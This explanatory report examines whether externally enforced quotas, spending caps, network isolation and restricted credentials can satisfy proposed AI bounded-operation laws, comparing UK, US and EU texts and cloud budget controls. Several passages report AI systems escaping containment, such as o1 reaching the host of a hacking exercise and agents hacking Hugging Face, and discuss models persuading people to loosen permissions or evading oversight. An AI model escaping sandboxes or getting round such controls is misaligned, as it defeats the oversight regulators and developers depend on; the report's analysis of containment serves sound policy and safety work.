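# Can externally enforced resource and access limits satisfy a legal bounded-operation requirement for AI?

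## What a bounded-operation requirement asks, and where a bound can sit

A bounded-operation requirement is a legal duty to specify what an AI system may do or reach, and to show that the system stays within those limits. Proposals for such a duty require this demonstration before the system runs, as an engineer calculates a bridge's load before traffic crosses it. They are less clear about where the bound has to sit. It could sit in the model itself, if the developer trains a model that lacks some dangerous ability. It could also sit in the surrounding infrastructure, if the developer runs a model that has the ability but gives it nothing to use the ability on. The infrastructure route is much easier with present methods, because quotas and permissions are ordinary engineering, while nobody can yet say with much confidence what a large general model is unable to do. How hard the requirement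 is to meet therefore depends largely on whether a regulator may accept the infrastructure route.

A current AI model is mostly a very large set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running a trained model on new inputs. A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a payment service. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps to work through a task. United Nations University describes agents as systems that plan, use tools, access files, maintain memory and act across digital environments. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where software can run without reaching anything outside it.

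The model artifact is the file that contains the model's weights, and anyone who has it can copy it and run it elsewhere. A deployment is one running instance of the model together with its tools, data, permissions and infrastructure. One artifact can therefore be used in thousands of deployments, which differ in what they can access and do. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, often in an environment the developer does not control.

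### External limits and intrinsic bounds

An external limit is a restriction enforced by infrastructure outside the model. A firm that has an agent pay its suppliers could use several kinds. A compute quota caps the processing the deployment may use in a given time. A spending cap limits the money it may spend, whether on compute or through the payments it makes. Network isolation blocks every connection the firm has not expressly allowed, so the agent might reach only the bank and the invoice database. Restricted credentials are keys or tokens that permit only named actions on named resources, usually for a short time, so the agent can pay a supplier already on the list but cannot add one.

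Limits of this sort are familiar in work on agent safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes "risk budgets" that cap an agent's tool calls, spending and external writes over a long task. Where several agents work together, it describes a central "governor" that enforces budgets and stop conditions across all of them. The survey also notes that these controls require more monitoring and reduce autonomy, and that the governor can become a single point of failure.

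An intrinsic bound is a restriction built into the model itself through its design, training data or training, so every copy has it. It may be an inability, as in a model that never learned any chemistry, or a learned disposition, as in a model trained to refuse certain requests. A regulator may well want to treat the two differently, since a model that refuses requests still has the ability to fulfill them.

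If somebody copies the supplier agent's weights to another server, any intrinsic bound goes with them, but the quota, spending cap, firewall and credentials do not. An intrinsic bound does little to protect the payment run, though, because a model with no hacking ability can still pay the wrong supplier a million pounds. A spending cap can prevent that payment.

### Where the requirement comes from

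The requirement in this form comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to hold off superintelligence for at least twenty years. The plan's safety conditions include that no AI should improve other AIs, no AI should be able to break out of its environment, and nobody should build "unbounded" AIs. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the last condition in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He says that engineers can calculate how much a bridge or a nuclear plant will withstand before they build it, whereas AI developers finish a training run without knowing what the model can do and may still be discovering new abilities a year later. The condition would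 require developers to state before deployment what a system will and will not be able to do.

Miotti gives examples of systems that would pass. The developer of a neural network that scans images for cancer can point out that the network trained only on cancer pictures, outputs only text, and has no access to anything that executes code. AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, produces only protein structures, and its developer can be even more confident if the model has no tools that could put its output to other uses. The developer of a fully general model might guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any from the rest of the data. Miotti would accept that as proof that the model cannot talk about chemistry.

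The chemistry example relies only on an intrinsic bound. The cancer scanner example is mixed, because its lack of a code interpreter is an external limit, and someone could supply one at any time. Miotti adds that the rule need not prescribe a method and that companies should find their own. On that reading, the people who framed the condition neither excluded external limits nor called them sufficient.

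*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign to bring these ideas to lawmakers, has the same ambiguity. One of its policies would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it "will not use forbidden capabilities". A model that can hack arguably will not use that capability in a sandbox with nothing to hack. But the plan also calls for prohibiting dangerous capabilities themselves, such as hacking and automated AI research, and a sandbox does not remove those from the model.

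No statute in force appears to contain a bounded-operation requirement in this form. The nearest existing rules require less. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the frameworks under which developers must assess and mitigate the risk of losing control of a system. A developer can do both without stating a bound that the system stays inside.

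Two bills from September 2026 go further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the UK Parliament. It defines the banned system by its capabilities and would have ministers prescribe precautions during training. It is a private member's bill, and both Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) rate the chances of such bills as poor. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports an American bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

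### Two attempts to define a bound

Campaign documents do not say what makes a system bounded. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, tries to define it. According to the post, a Bounded AI may have large effects, but they stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints inside it. An AI is unbounded if nobody can put a *justified* upper bound on its capabilities that rules out catastrophe. The word "justified" matters for a legal test because a harmless system still counts as unbounded if nobody can show that it is harmless.

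To apply the definition, Mateusz asks how large the system's effects can be inside and outside the domain, and how readily human operators can interrupt them in each place. The answers form a specification, and the system is bounded if that specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. Operators need stronger assurance that they can interrupt the effects when those possible effects are larger or less certain.

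In one example, a laboratory assistant searches for drug candidates and tests them in vitro or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissue models. It needs to read the literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology, which would help it persuade people, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself to outside systems. These are intrinsic bounds. A trustworthy outside party also checks every experiment before it runs, which is an external limit. A second example, a software-writing agent, is harder to bound because its forbidden capabilities include deliberately planting backdoors, and it is hard to see how a model could write good software but be unable to write a flaw into it. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when useful and dangerous capabilities are this hard to separate, and concedes that such domains are common.

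The post's optimism about intrinsic bounds rests partly on the uneven abilities of models at the time, such as a reasoning model that could answer doctoral-level questions but not play noughts and crosses well. That is a poor basis for a legal showing, since the next model may close the gap. Mateusz's distinction between the model and the "joint system", the model plus everything around it, is more durable. Agent software can expand the model's capabilities and monitoring can shrink them, so measurement should cover the joint system, whose capabilities alone determine the effects that matter.

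*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a June 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, led from Oxford, starts from the joint system. It calls an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, when some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or affordances (its opportunities to affect the world) keeps it from attaining all of those goals perfectly or without cost. Its examples of hard constraints include a limited context window, a fixed inference budget, a permission system and a ban on outside communication. Soft constraints, such as penalties for impact, only make certain behaviour costly. The definition covers both external limits and intrinsic bounds, and treats boundedness as a property of a system in a given family of environments.

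Their chess example shows why the kind of bound has to fit the kind of system. One player looks up each position in a stored table of past games, and another runs a chess engine that searches ahead. Extra computing time during a game makes the engine stronger but doesn't help the player using the table. A compute quota would therefore restrain the engine but have little effect on the table player, even though both play the same game for the same goal.

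The paper builds on this to propose a design, the bounded multi-agent system. It replaces one broad agent with specialised agents that each have a narrow scope and exchange work through interfaces people can inspect. In an office assistant, for instance, no single agent should have private user data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. A reviewer can check each agent against a short contract stating what it may receive, produce, call, read and consume, and which records it must leave. The argument draws more on firms, markets and living organisms than on experiments with AI, and Hyland and colleagues acknowledge gaps. Useful and dangerous capabilities may not separate cleanly, and agents that are individually predictable may behave unpredictably together. A coordinating agent with access to everything would also recreate the broad system that the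 design was meant to avoid.

### Three positions

The case for relying on external limits starts from the observation that an AI system needs access to cause harm. Stix and colleagues separate a system's intrinsic factors, its capabilities and propensities, from its extrinsic ones, which are its deployment context, its affordances, and the permissions that govern their use. A system that cannot send email cannot persuade people by email, however skilled it is at persuasion. One that can open a social media site but lacks permission to post can only read. Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on the extrinsic factors for now, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Regulators can already check a list of permissions without settling those questions.

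Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against deliberate misuse must sit mainly outside the model. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the email is malicious because of the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. However, they have in mind defences such as email scanners at the point of attack, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. Their argument shows that proof at the model level is sometimes impossible, but it does not show that a quota is enough.

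Research on testing also supports this. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a model's test scores alone cannot justify claims about how it behaves in use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model that is safe when it only writes text may become unsafe once it has tools. Older branches of engineering already assess systems in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving vehicles, which engineers assess for a stated range of road layouts, speed limits and weather.

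Those who would count only intrinsic bounds reply that the environment can change. A deployer may add a tool, an administrator may loosen a permission, or someone may copy the weights, and the system then runs under conditions the regulator did not approve. A capable enough system might also change its environment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compares limits around such a system to a jail cell that the prisoner can open, and cites OpenAI's 2024 testing of its o1 model. A hacking exercise was broken, and the model gained access to the machine hosting the exercise, started a fresh environment and solved the exercise there. It got past only one layer of containment. *Law-Following AI* reaches a related conclusion from legal theory, that the law should require developers to design agents to obey legal duties, which would put the restraint in the agent wherever it runs.

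If developers keep discovering abilities long after release, few can prove that a general model lacks a particular ability. Miotti thinks general systems can be bounded in principle but says nobody has done it. For now, an intrinsic-only rule would admit narrow systems like AlphaFold and exclude nearly every general-purpose model. Some supporters of the rule might welcome that, but it would turn a duty to show bounds into something close to a ban on them.

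The remaining position combines the two. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes a mild form of this position: some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and blanket rules for either do not help. Mateusz makes the stronger argument that restrictions added after training work only on a model too limited to get round them, so the restrictions and the model's limitations have to match. Stix and colleagues also expect their extrinsic controls to weaken over time, as commercial pressure widens permissions and future systems become able to circumvent the controls or persuade people to grant more permissions.

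If that is right, a developer who chose external limits to avoid proving anything about the model still has to prove that this model cannot get out of this sandbox with these credentials. That claim is much narrower, and easier to prove, than the claim that the model could do no harm anywhere.

### The questions in order

The developer has to show that the system meets the requirement, and the regulator has to judge whether it does. Both work through a sequence of steps, and a mistake in an early step undermines the later ones.

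1. Does the law bound what the model is able to do, what the deployment does, or what harm results? And does the duty fall on the developer or the deployer?
2. Which quotas, caps, network rules and credentials would hold the system inside that bound, and at what settings?
3. Do the limits work when someone tries to defeat them? Agents got out of supposedly isolated environments in 2026, so the regulator needs test results as well as a configuration file.
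4. What can the developer show about the model itself, and would it survive copying or further training?
5. Should the approval attach to the model artifact or to the deployment?
6. Which later changes, by the developer or by a deployer, may go ahead under the old approval, and which need a new one?
7. How can the regulator tell, months afterwards, that the environment now running is the one it approved?
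8. Given all this, for which systems and which harms may external limits carry the showing alone?

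## Reading the law for what must be bounded and by whom

Suppose one statute forbids running a model that is able to break into computer networks, and another forbids running such a model only in conditions that allow it to do so. A developer who keeps the model on a machine with no outside connection breaks the first and complies with the second. The developer therefore has to determine whether the law limits the model's abilities or its operating conditions before spending money on firewalls.

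### Five questions for any text

The answers to five questions usually decide whether an external limit can count.

1. Is the object of the duty the model, the system or the deployment?
2. Must that object be unable to do the forbidden thing, or is it enough to show that it does not do it?
3. Does the law count what the object could do after an easy modification?
4. Who holds the duty?
5. At what moment does somebody test compliance?

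A legal duty that applies to the model can be met only by limits built into it, because external controls such as firewalls are not part of the model. A duty on the deployment also covers quotas, credentials and network rules, because they are part of what the regulator is judging. Most drafters write "system", and their definitions often leave unclear whether it means the model and the software sold with it or everything that is running, including permissions set by a customer unknown to the developer.

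Whether an AI is unable to do something also depends on whether the law is assessing the model or its deployment. The supplier agent's restricted credentials make its deployment unable to add a supplier, although the model may know how. Where the law requires a developer to show only that the forbidden act does not happen, the developer can offer weaker evidence, such as test results, a trained refusal or months of clean logs.

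External limits are unlikely to satisfy a law that counts what a system could do after easy modification, because engineers design these limits to be changed. An administrator can raise a quota in a minute, so the quota would not count as a bound under such a law. A careful law would specify for whom the modification must be easy. The deployer's administrator can open the firewall, but an ordinary customer cannot, and someone who has stolen the weights can run the model outside it.

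Who holds the duty matters because people can only vouch for what they control. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can promise a quota, but one that hands over the weights cannot. A deployer who takes the weights can promise a firewall but knows little about what the model has learned. What can be shown also depends on when the law requires it. During training, a developer can show a cap on the training run but not limits on a deployment that doesn't exist yet. Before release, the regulator sees a planned environment. During operation, it sees the real one, which may no longer match the plan.

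### The UK bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill leaves very little room for external limits. ControlAI published a draft before Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons quotes the bill's definition of the banned system, which differs from the draft's by one word. The section numbers below refer to the draft, and other provisions may have changed before the bill reached Parliament.

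Section 3 covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because of its capabilities to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer would have only a weak argument that a system on an isolated machine falls outside this definition because it cannot damage anything. The definition attributes the damage to the system's capabilities, which isolation leaves intact, and a system that could subvert the intelligence services could presumably also subvert the people who maintain its firewall. The developer's reading is still possible, because the draft defines an AI system only by its ability to adapt in ways its developers did not fully specify, and leaves open whether the machine around the model is part of the system.

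The argument also fails because section 7 bans developing such a system as well as running it, so a developer can commit the offence before the system runs. The developer must act intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Someone accused of the intentional offence cannot plead that they worked under a code of practice or other voluntary arrangement meant to limit the danger, so a sandbox the developer chose to adopt is not a defence to that charge.

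When assessing recklessness, a court must consider under section 8(4)(a) any precautions beyond the legal minimum, except those "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent, the development" of the banned system. If a laboratory trained a model in a building with no network connection, the court would disregard the isolation, since it only manages what comes out of training. If a laboratory instead removed hacking material from the training data and capped the computing power of the run, the court could give weight to the filtering, and arguably to the cap. The cap is an external limit, but it also affects what the model becomes, so it can help prevent the development of a banned system as well as contain one.

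Section 5 of the draft has ministers list "precursor skills" whose growth suggests that a system is approaching superintelligence, beginning with cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The system must be able to exercise the skill independently, but it still counts as independent if a person only supplies resources or access, or carries out actions at the system's direction. A system that needs a person to connect it to the internet can therefore still meet the test, and withholding access does little to show that it lacks the skill.

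The bill comes closer to covering ordinary products than its title suggests. The money skill covers the capability to obtain, control or direct financial assets sufficient to acquire services or other resources. An agent that pays suppliers already directs financial assets. A firm could argue that an agent with a spending cap never directs enough to matter, but the test is what the system is capable of, and the cap is a limit set by the firm. Section 7 treats work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. Read literally, that could include training a purchasing agent to handle money better. Ministers could soften the effect through the regulations, which the draft requires to impose a burden proportionate to the risk.

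Those regulations come under section 13, and the precautions they must include are all intrinsic bounds or steps towards them. Developers would have to filter the training data, ensure training does not reward the precursor skills, and look for seemingly harmless abilities that might carry over into dangerous ones. Ministers could add other precautions, but only to avoid material improvements in the skills, which a firewall around the finished model does not prevent.

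Much of the burden of showing that the precautions work falls on the government. Before making the regulations, the minister must lay a statement before Parliament setting out the threats, how each precaution is expected to reduce them, and why the set is adequate. The minister must review it at least every six months. ControlAI's earlier idea of a bounded-operation requirement has the developer argue that its system is safe, whereas here the developer mostly has to follow the listed precautions. A breach connected with the risk counts as recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

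External limits still matter at three points. When sentencing, a court must consider steps the offender took to limit or mitigate the risk. If a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, the minister may direct a developer or operator to restrict how it uses a system, for up to six months at a time, even if nobody has broken the law. The minister must first consider whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate, and a developer with tight credentials and a tested sandbox could propose those. Finally, inspectors may test a system together with its interfaces and tools, so they would at least see the limits in operation.

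Deployers face narrower liability, because Section 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligent system intentionally, but not recklessly. The bill is unlikely to bind anyone soon. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

### "Can easily be modified"

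The American ban, at least as its sponsors first described it, would be even harder to satisfy with external limits. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

Under the summary's modification wording, a developer cannot use a compute quota to show that a system lacks human-level performance, because raising the quota is about as easy as a modification can be. The quota might have helped if the summary had stopped at "exhibits", since some systems, such as chess engines, perform worse with less computing time, and a tightly limited one might never exhibit human-level performance. Nor can the developer avoid the modification wording by arguing that the quota is not part of the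 "AI system" and that raising it therefore modifies nothing. If the quota is outside the system, it cannot help to show what the system lacks.

The summary has another test, for systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and the modification wording does not apply to it. A developer could say that a system with no connections may be able to plan such a thing but could not execute it. This is the best argument the text offers for an external limit, but it is too weak to support a compliance case. "Capabilities" again refers to what is in the system itself. The new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and isolating a system leaves those capabilities in place.

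It is unclear whether the modification wording survived. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the text introduced on 23 September and gives both tests without that wording. Its version of the performance test also differs, covering systems that beat people in *most* domains or tasks. Dropping the words "easily be modified" would have reopened the argument about quotas, so a developer should check the bill itself for them.

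The same bill would pause work on advanced systems, which it defines in a completely different way. Stan reports a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the figure above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Sandboxing a trained model doesn't change how many operations were used to train it. A quota can limit that number by stopping the training run below the threshold, and a cloud provider's records could prove that it did. The pause would last until the new department had staff and rules, after which any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. The department's rules would determine whether a charter could rest on external limits.

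### Constraints the system cannot override

The European Union's 2024 AI Act leaves much more room for external limits. Its human oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

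An agent that screens job applications may ignore an instruction not to send rejections without a person's approval, so such an instruction fits the recital poorly. A trained refusal has the same weakness, since it is a pattern in the system's own behaviour. Credentials that do not permit sending email fit much better, provided that the agent cannot obtain others. On the recital's wording, an external limit may therefore be stronger evidence than an intrinsic one. The wording concerns override by the system, so a person's ability to loosen the constraint does not by itself disqualify it.

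"In-built" could still exclude a firewall that belongs to the deployer, but Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, separately or together. The provider may build measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, or identify measures suitable for the deployer to implement. A deployer's network rules can therefore count if the provider specified them in advance. Rules the deployer adds later may be sensible, but they don't help the provider show compliance.

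Under the Act, a system's "provider" may be a different company from the model's developer. A software company that builds the screening agent on a licensed model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that system, while the laboratory that trained the model has separate duties. This division of duties suits external limits because the software company can usually vouch for the agent's permissions much better than for the model's training data. A deployer that substantially modifies the system can take on the provider's duties.

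Article 14 covers human oversight, so a quota that runs with nobody watching may not be enough to satisfy it. Under Article 9, on risk management, providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then use control measures for the risks that remain. A provider that relies on a sandbox should therefore be ready to explain why it could not eliminate the risk through design.

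Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should also check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

### Laws that would require containment

Since the summer of 2026, some legislators have wanted the law to require external limits on AI. In July, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

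The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar position in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, one of which concerns controls on internal deployment, training and "enforceable containment". The word "enforceable" matters because the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A company can choose to isolate a model during training, but no frontier AI statute lets the government require it. The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation.

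The committee lists the absence of safety evidence before release and the safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps. This makes sense because containment, which is necessarily external, protects the public while the model is on the developer's premises. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer contain the model. Even a developer that fully met a containment duty would still have to account for what happens after release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would bound the result, leaving the developer to choose the means and to answer for them if they failed.

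California's Senate Bill 53, which is already in force, does not prescribe containment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight, but lets them choose the measures. A developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty, so a promise to isolate models during testing becomes a duty once it is in the framework. An external limit can therefore count under this law if the developer has chosen to include it.

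### The federal bills of December 2026

Three larger bills are now before the US Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. For someone relying on external limits, the differences between the bills matter more than these shared features.

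The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, comes closest to using the language of bounded operation. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to set "bounds" and keep to them. These could limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to a frontier model, such as computing power. The duty applies to the development process, not to a model or a deployment.

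A compute quota would directly satisfy a bound on inputs. If the law limits how much computing power a company may use to develop its next model, enforcing that limit is enough to comply, and nobody has to assess the model itself. A bound on the growth of capabilities is harder to satisfy with a quota. A better training method can produce a large gain from the same computing power, so the company would still have to measure each new model to learn whether its capabilities had stayed within the bound. Neither kind of bound limits what a finished system may access once it is running.

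CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A permission system that stops agents from launching training runs without a person's approval would be an obvious way to comply. It would need to guard against people approving runs without reviewing them, or the oversight would hardly be meaningful. At least one company the bill would regulate supports limiting the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation.

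For finished models, the SAFE AI Act relies on government standards and on evaluators placed inside the companies, who would test models before both internal and external deployment. A rule that applied only at release would not cover a model that escapes from a test. The wording of the standards would determine whether a model could meet them with the help of a sandbox. The draft bill also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An external limit has no special legal status under that part of the bill, but it may help the developer by preventing the harm.

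Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The wording could change, because the sponsors were still inviting comments when the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Whether external limits count would depend on the approval test, since a licensing scheme can accept them as licence conditions or ignore them. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it seems unlikely to impose a fixed containment duty of the kind Subramanyam sought. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer that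 satisfied a federal regulator with external limits might still have to meet a state law that does not accept them.

A narrower bill from July deals only with an external control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company would need a working way to do so. A switch in its own data centre would presumably meet that requirement, though it could not stop a copy running on someone else's machines.

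The table compares these texts on the five questions. "Open" means the answer depends on rules a regulator has not yet written or on wording that is not yet settled.

| Text | Object | Unable, or does not? | Easy modification | Duty holder | When tested | Could an external limit satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK superintelligence bill (ControlAI's draft) | System, defined by its capabilities | Unable | No express wording, but improving a precursor skill can count as development | Mainly developers; deployers who act intentionally | From training onwards, and at inspections | No, except perhaps a quota on training |
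| Sanders–Casar ban | System, defined by its capabilities | Unable | Counts in the sponsors' summary; open in the introduced text | Anyone who develops or deploys | From development onwards | No, if the modification wording stands |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Model, defined by training operations | Neither; the size of the training run decides | Irrelevant | Developers | During training | Only a quota that keeps training below 10²⁵ operations |
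| EU AI Act, Recital 73 and Article 14 | High-risk system | System unable to override its constraints | Not in these provisions | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Before sale, then in use | Yes, if the provider built it in or specified it |
| California SB 53 | Developer's published safety framework | Neither; the developer must follow the framework | No express wording | Large frontier developers | On publication and afterwards | Yes, as a measure in the framework |
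| SAFE AI Act, bounds on development | Development process | Company must keep within the bounds | Irrelevant | Developers | During development | Yes for inputs; not alone for growth in capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act, safety standards | Model | Open | Open | Developers | Before internal or external deployment | Open |
| MONITOR Act | Model | Open | Open | Developers | Before release | Open, perhaps as a licence condition |
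| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Model | No binding federal standard | Open | Developers | At evaluation | No fixed standard to satisfy |
| Lieu "kill switch" bill | Model as the company runs it | Company must be able to stop it | Open | AI companies | In an emergency | Yes, for copies the company controls |

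## Setting compute quotas and spending caps

Where the law accepts external limits, a quota or spending cap is the easiest to write into a filing because it is a number. A regulator can learn little from that number until the developer explains what the control counts, how quickly it acts and whether it stops anything, since several products that cloud providers sell as "budgets" only send emails.

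### What each control counts

A rate limit restricts use per second or per minute. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a provider might allow a customer 100,000 tokens a minute. The service refuses requests once the customer reaches the limit. An agent that runs day and night under this limit can still process 144 million tokens a day, so a rate limit slows a system down without capping its total use in the long run. A token quota caps total use for a day, a month or the whole life of the deployment.

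An accelerator quota limits how many accelerators an account may hold at once. Accelerators are the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that train and run AI models. A quota of eight allows at most 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, however the customer schedules the work.

The service can enforce these quotas as requests arrive because it counts usage itself. A spending cap on computing lags behind actual use, because the provider knows what a customer has spent only after its billing system has collected usage records and applied prices and discounts. A cap on payments can work faster if the firm with the supplier agent sets it at its bank, which can check each payment before making it. The firm needs both caps because its cloud budget does not include the invoices that the agent pays.

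### Which budgets stop spending

When spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, passes a budget's threshold, the customer is notified but their resources keep running, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets. The customer can also set the notification to start a program. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* gives an example with a $1,000 monthly budget, where the program stops the less important virtual machines (rented computers) at 80% of the budget and all of them at 100%.

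AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also combines alerts with optional actions. An action can stop machines that are already running or deny an account the right to create new resources. But AWS warns that if its Auto Scaling service manages the stopped machines, the service will restart or replace them unless a second action removes the permissions it relies on.

Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes ordinary budgets, which only send alerts. Its *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a hard cap, in public preview, that pauses new use of a service once the estimated cost passes the limit. Requests already in progress run to completion, and persistent resources such as storage continue to add charges. Only four services are eligible, including the Gemini models and Google's agent platform. Virtual machines that the customer rents directly are not eligible, so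 if an agent uses them alongside an eligible service, the cap covers only part of its spending.

The hard cap is also easy to undo. Google lifts the pause automatically at the start of the next month. An administrator can lift it sooner, and the cap will not trigger again that month unless somebody raises the budget amount. If the firm moves the project to another billing account, Google deletes the cap. A regulator who relies on a cap when approving a deployment should therefore ask who can lift it and check that the agent's credentials do not allow the agent to do so.

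A cruder way to stop spending on Google Cloud is to write a program that disconnects the whole project from its billing account when an alert arrives, which shuts down every Google Cloud service in the project. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* provides sample code but warns that it does not guarantee the customer will stay within budget. The Python version runs in simulation mode by default. Until someone changes that setting, the program logs "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" without disabling billing.

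| Budget | What happens at the limit | How late the cost data is | What one budget can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure budget | Notification; the customer can attach a program that stops machines | 8–24 hours, then a check every 24 hours | A resource group, a subscription or something larger |
| AWS budget | Notification; optional actions can deny new resources or stop machines | Updates typically 8–12 hours apart | An account, including a member account tracked from the organisation's management account |
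| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Notification; the customer can attach a program that disables billing | Usually within a day, sometimes longer | Everything on one billing account |
| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of the service pauses | Shorter, because Google estimates the cost, but not instant | One service in one project |

### How far spending can overshoot

Suppose a deployment with a $5,000 spending cap spends $40 a minute. It reaches the cap after 125 minutes. If the cost data arrives eight hours late, the deployment spends another $19,200 before anything can stop it. The total is $24,200, nearly five times the cap stated in the filing.

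The eight-hour lag is at the short end of the range AWS describes. With twelve hours between updates, the overshoot is $28,800. On Azure, the data can be 24 hours late, the next check can come 24 hours after that, and the email normally follows within an hour. In the worst case, the email arrives after 49 hours, when the overshoot has reached $117,600.

The overshoot is the rate of spending multiplied by the lag, so a developer can shrink it by reducing either one. Some providers offer a shorter lag. Snowflake's *Sep 25, 2025* (2025), a release note from the data-storage company, announces that customers can have their budgets updated hourly for an extra computing charge. An hour's lag would cut the overshoot in the example to $2,400.

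Reducing the spending rate is more dependable, because a quota on tokens or chips limits use without relying on billing data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an Nvidia H100 at $2.50 an hour for its own experiments. At that price, $40 a minute rents 960 chips. A quota of 100 chips would limit chip spending to $250 an hour and the eight-hour overshoot to $2,000.

Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the amount they can afford, but a fast-spending system needs a larger margin. If the law or the licence sets an absolute limit of $25,000, the developer in the example has to set the cap at $5,800. If the absolute limit is $10,000, no cap will guarantee compliance, because the system can spend that much in just over four hours, before any cost data arrives. The accurate figure for a filing is the cap plus the most the system could spend during the lag. Where the provider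 does not publish the lag, as with Google's hard cap, the developer has to measure it.

### One account or many

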